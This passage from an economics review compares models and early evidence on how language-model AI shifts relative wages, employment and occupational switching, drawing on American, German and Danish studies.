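Carpena and Galle take the size of their productivity shock from an experiment. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave randomly chosen consultants at the Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4, and those with access finished tasks 25.1 per cent faster. For other occupations, Carpena and Galle multiply this gain by the share of the occupation's tasks that ChatGPT could help people do in half the time, divided by the same share for management analysts. For administrative services the ratio is 0.54, so labour productivity rises by 0.54 × 25.1, or about 14 per cent. For mechanics and transport workers it rises by 1.5 per cent.

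| Occupation | Exposure relative to management analysts | Change in real wage |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative services | 0.54 | +3.6% |
| Scientific technicians | 0.42 | +3.5% |
| Machine operators | 0.12 | +4.6% |
| Mechanics and transport | 0.06 | +4.8% |

Technicians gain least, even though administrative workers are more exposed, because Carpena and Galle assume that language models replace technicians more readily (an η of 2.51 instead of 2.1). Technicians' share of employment falls by 2.5 per cent, while that of mechanics and transport workers grows by almost 1.5 per cent. Employment changes in the two groups therefore differ by about 4 percentage points, and pay changes by only 1.3. In the one-market model, demand for technicians falls by only 3 to 4 per cent relative to demand for mechanics, about a tenth of the shock to the textile machine operators. The shock is based on GPT-4,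 which dates from 2023, and one that matched current models would be larger.

Carpena and Galle also extend the model to include unemployment and hours of work. Real income then rises by 8.7 per cent, about twice the 4.3 per cent rise in hourly pay, because more people work and they work longer hours. Using elasticities from earlier research, they assume that each 1 per cent rise in hourly pay increases hours worked by 0.4 per cent and the employment rate by 0.6 per cent. Employment rises because employers advertise more jobs when workers produce more. In this version AI cannot raise unemployment as long as it raises average pay, so the 8.7 per cent figure is not evidence about whether AI will put people out of work.

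Income gains differ little between education groups. People who did not finish high school gain 9.3 per cent, and people with postgraduate degrees gain 8.6 per cent. More than half of those who did not finish high school work in the two occupations with the fastest wage growth.

### German occupations after 2022

Böhm and colleagues assume a much larger shock and leave out any gain common to all workers. Their projections cover 126 German occupations and, unlike their historical estimates, include women, eastern Germans and part-time workers. They recalculate the relative elasticities from job moves between 2012 and 2021, and keep θ at 4.8 and σ at 2.1. They base the demand shocks on a 2022 survey in which the IAB, a German employment research institute, asked experts what share of each occupation's tasks existing technology could replace.

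We cannot tell from the share of replaceable tasks how far demand will fall. Böhm and colleagues therefore subtract the average share and rescale the rest, so that the shocks vary as much as those of 1985 to 2010. An occupation with an average share is assigned a shock of zero, and one with a below-average share is assigned a rise in demand, even if technology does not raise demand there. A projected wage rise thus means only that pay will grow faster than average, and the projections would be the same whether technology lowered every wage by 5 per cent or raised every wage by 20 per cent.

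| Occupation | Yearly wage effect of its own shock | Yearly effect of shocks elsewhere | Total per year | Share of employment, start and after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building construction | +1.01% | −0.17% | +0.84% | 0.79%, 0.99% |
| IT consulting and sales | +0.66% | −0.11% | +0.54% | 0.95%, 1.15% |
| Laboratory work in medicine | −0.35% | +0.38% | +0.03% | 0.39%, 0.35% |
| Machine building and operating | −0.87% | −0.38% | −1.25% | 3.70%, 3.32% |

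Laboratory work in medicine shrinks by a tenth while its relative pay stays the same. Its tasks are easier to replace than average, which by itself would lower pay by 0.35 per cent a year. But the experts considered doctors' work among the hardest to replace, so relative demand for doctors rises, and past job moves suggest that the two occupations compete for the same people. This competition alone raises laboratory pay by 0.24 per cent a year, and other occupations add another 0.14.

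Over ten years, the projected net flow from laboratories to human medicine is 11 per cent of laboratory workers. So many technicians seem unlikely to qualify as doctors. Böhm and colleagues calculate flows relative to what would have happened at unchanged wages, so some of the flow may instead be people who stay in medicine when they would otherwise have taken laboratory jobs. IZA's summary gives moves from laboratory work to nursing as an example of a common switch, but the projected net flow into nursing and related work is below 1 per cent.

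Machine operators, by contrast, have few good alternatives in similar occupations, because demand also falls for metalworkers and welders. Some move to less similar work, such as driving or construction. Across all 126 occupations, the projected changes imply that roughly 60 per cent of a shock reaches wages, compared with just over 50 per cent if labour supply were equally elastic in every occupation.

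The projections cover all current technology, not only AI, and they use expert ratings from 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. IT consulting is projected to grow by a fifth because the experts rated its tasks as harder to replace than average, and they might not do so today.

### When exposure raises demand

Koca's *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025) gives a very different picture of computer work in Germany. Koca asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes, and counted the tasks that passed as fully automated. By this generous measure, AI could automate 59 per cent of tasks in computer science and IT, 61 per cent in finance and accounting, and 21 per cent in operating vehicles.

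In Koca's model too, switching protects exposed workers but adds competition for people already in the occupations those workers move into. A translator who has an advantage only in translating may do badly, while a computer scientist might move into engineering. Koca estimates these alternatives from German records for 1998 to 2021, dividing workers into four types by what they earned in 34 occupations and how they moved between them. The estimated cost of leaving an occupation ranges from 16 per cent of the average wage for people in farming or textile work to 101 per cent for those in business management.

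In the simulation, however, exposed occupations gain workers. Suppose that AI takes over a share m of an occupation's tasks at no cost. Workers spend all their time on the remaining tasks, so each produces M = 1/(1 − m) times as much as before. If the number of workers stays the same, output also rises by a factor of M, and its price changes by a factor of M<sup>−1/ψ</sup>, where ψ is the final-demand elasticity. Pay therefore changes by a factor of

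M<sup>1 − 1/ψ</sup>

Koca sets ψ at 1.78, which makes the exponent 0.44. Before anyone changes occupation, and leaving aside effects common to all occupations, pay rises by 51 per cent in finance and accounting and by 11 per cent for vehicle operators. Demand for accountants therefore rises by about 36 per cent relative to demand for vehicle operators. As a result, the largest flow of workers is from manufacturing and construction, the least exposed group of occupations, to business, law and administration, the most exposed, where they compete with people whose own tasks AI has taken over.

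If ψ were below 1, the exponent would be negative, and pay would fall most where AI does the most work. Koca compares these results with a Danish study by Smeets, Tian and Traiberman, which sets the elasticity of substitution between sectors at only 0.2 and finds that lower-income workers end up worse off in absolute terms.

Wages rise overall in Koca's simulation, but two types of specialist, who make up 45 per cent of workers, fall behind two types of generalist. This fits Ek's Swedish finding that generalists escaped most of the loss from the decline of routine work. Koca's explanation, that specialists lose their advantage when they move, is less convincing. Workers of one specialist type make most of the moves into business and administration, yet they still fall behind. Koca also measures the other types' strengths relative to this type, which sets its own strengths to zero by definition,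 so it is unclear whether these workers are specialists.

### Why the projections differ

| | Carpena and Galle | Böhm and colleagues | Koca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | ChatGPT could halve the time | Any current technology could replace the worker | A language model could halve the time, counted as full automation |
| Relative demand in the most exposed occupations | Falls by a few per cent | Falls as in the declining occupations of 1985–2010 | Rises by tens of per cent |
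| Labour supply | Elasticities of 1.4 to 5.4, by age and kind of move | Average elasticity of about 2.2, different for each pair | Four types of worker, with a cost of leaving each occupation |
| Gain from higher output | Included | Left out | Included |

The differences in labour supply affect how large the wage gaps become. Which occupations fall behind depends instead on the second row, for which there is little direct evidence. Carpena and Galle choose their values partly to fit early findings on employment in exposed occupations, so their results don't independently predict those findings.

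The projections by Fan and by Althoff and Reichardt also depend on the shock they assume. Fan assumes that AI exposure has the same effect on wages as automation exposure, and Althoff and Reichardt's main results assume that everyone uses AI.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The largest gap in the American data is among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. That difference is close to what Carpena and Galle's simulation would suggest.

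Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Carpena and Galle's model cannot reproduce this difference between young and experienced workers, because a shock in the model changes demand for everyone in an occupation by the same percentage.

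Young workers' employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's model Claude to do tasks for them. It has not fallen in this way in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help them do tasks themselves, and employment of workers over 40 has grown slightly faster there than in other occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, and part of the later decline reverses that boom. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, was 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has fallen by 30 points since. The end of the boom can explain 13 of those points but hardly the other 17.

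Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the estimated gap since 2022 between those two fifths from 18 points to 9. Either something other than AI has hurt young graduates, or AI is best at replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach. The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points at the ADP firms but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimated 19 per cent shortfall may therefore be far too high for the country as a whole.

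*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) finds a similar decline in early-career employment in Denmark. The study links survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations to official records up to December 2024. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce early-career employment more than others did. This weakens the case that AI caused the Danish decline but does not rule it out. A firm without AI may hire fewer beginners because competitors with AI are taking its customers, or because it expects to need fewer people soon.

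### What has happened to pay

At the ADP firms, base pay has grown at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations. Hiring fewer beginners raises average experience and pay, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also look separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among stayers, real pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, for older workers as well as young ones. Young hires' starting pay had no clear relation to exposure, and older hires' starting pay rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. These differences are small. Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

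Other American studies disagree even about the direction of the wage effect. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) finds that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT appeared, whereas Edlich and Slok find slower wage growth there.

Humlum and Vestergaard compare Danes who use chatbots with similar people who do not, and find no effect on earnings, hours or hourly wages. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they can rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. This shows that users have not turned their reported time savings into higher pay, but it does not measure pass-through. If AI lowered the value of accountants' work, accountants who never used a chatbot would lose as much as those who did, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the loss.

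### Why employment might fall without a fall in pay

In the one-market model, a large fall in employment with little change in pay means that labour supply is elastic. With a θ of 3.12, a 19 per cent shortfall in employment should come with a fall in relative pay of about 6 per cent. With 5.38, Carpena and Galle's estimate for workers under 33 who move between routine and non-routine work, pay should fall by about 3.5 per cent. People choosing their first occupation may respond even more strongly, since they have no experience to lose. A pay gap of 2 or 3 per cent would be easy to miss in data on base pay, so elastic supply remains a possible explanation. If it is correct, most of the young people who would have taken these jobs have found others that suit them almost as well.

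Rigid wages would produce the same figures, but would be much worse for young people. If employers keep starting pay where it is when demand falls, they reduce employment by σ times the demand shock. With a σ of 1.34, a 14 per cent fall in demand is enough to explain the shortfall, compared with 20 per cent if pay is flexible and θ is 3.12. If experienced workers can easily do beginners' tasks, σ is higher for beginners, and at a σ of 5 a fall of only 4 per cent would be enough. Applicants who are not hired lose out, although nobody's pay has changed. The pass-through formula does not apply here, because it assumes that pay adjusts until everyone who wants the job at that pay can have it.

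Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention rigid wages as a possible explanation, and the way employment fell fits it. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, while the rate at which young workers left those jobs fell at least as much as elsewhere. An employer that shrinks by not replacing workers who leave doesn't need to cut anyone's pay. The explanation is less persuasive in Denmark, where most workers in the occupations that Humlum and Vestergaard study negotiate pay every year. Chatbot use has no significant effect on pay there, even where wage-setting is most flexible, although the study's comparison of users with non-users could miss a fall in pay that affected both groups.

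A general slowdown in hiring could also hit exposed occupations hardest, even if AI had no effect. Many of these occupations require a degree, so a larger share of their workers start at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze quickly reduces the number of 22- to 25-year-olds. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar divergence in jobs that do not need a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

Supply may have fallen along with demand. If students expect AI to replace programmers, some will choose another career. With a σ of 1.34, pay stays the same if, for example, demand falls by 14 per cent and supply by 19. Employment then falls by 19 per cent, as it would with rigid wages.

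Firms that hire fewer beginners may also choose better ones. Starting pay would then look stable even if the same applicant would now receive a lower offer. Looking only at new hires removes the effect of longer experience, but not the effect of more selective hiring.

The explanations differ in what they imply for applications, pay offers and the people who did not get the jobs.

| Explanation | Applicants per vacancy | Pay offered to the same applicant | Young people who would have had these jobs |
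|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic supply | Little lasting change | Slightly lower | In other work they like almost as much |
| Rigid wages | More | Unchanged | Unemployed, still searching or in worse jobs |
| Fewer people want the work | Little change | Unchanged | In other work by choice |
| Better recruits hide a pay cut | Little lasting change | Clearly lower | In other work they like less |

Payroll records contain none of this information. They show that total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at the ADP firms fell by 1.9 per cent, while employment in every older group grew. Less exposed jobs at these firms therefore did not absorb all the young people who would have worked in exposed ones. Some may have found jobs elsewhere, including at new businesses, which the ADP sample largely misses.

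### Has anyone measured switching?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in the rate at which workers move between more and less exposed occupations. They add that Tucker's work with US government records is consistent with this. The models would predict this result if pay has hardly changed, because workers would then have no new reason to leave. The result is therefore weak evidence about how many would leave if pay fell. Switching is also hard to measure in a fixed set of firms, since most people who change employer disappear from the records.

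Humlum and Vestergaard do observe chatbot users changing occupation, but the users tend to move into occupations where chatbots are more useful. By December 2024, users were more likely than similar non-users to have switched. The largest moves were into IT support and office work, which do not require formal qualifications. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. People who are ambitious or about to change jobs may be more likely to try a chatbot, so AI may not have caused the moves. If it did, the moves are an early sign that AI increases the supply of labour to exposed occupations, as in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model.

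Neither study follows people who leave an exposed occupation after demand for their work has fallen, or compares their pay before and after. The Danish records would allow this, because they show every employee's occupation, hours and earnings for each month since 2008. Researchers could compare how often people left exposed and unexposed occupations before and after 2022, where they went and what they earned there. Young people who never got an exposed job are harder to identify, because they have no previous occupation. Researchers would have to compare graduates of the same courses in successive years, including those without work, to find out what happened to them.
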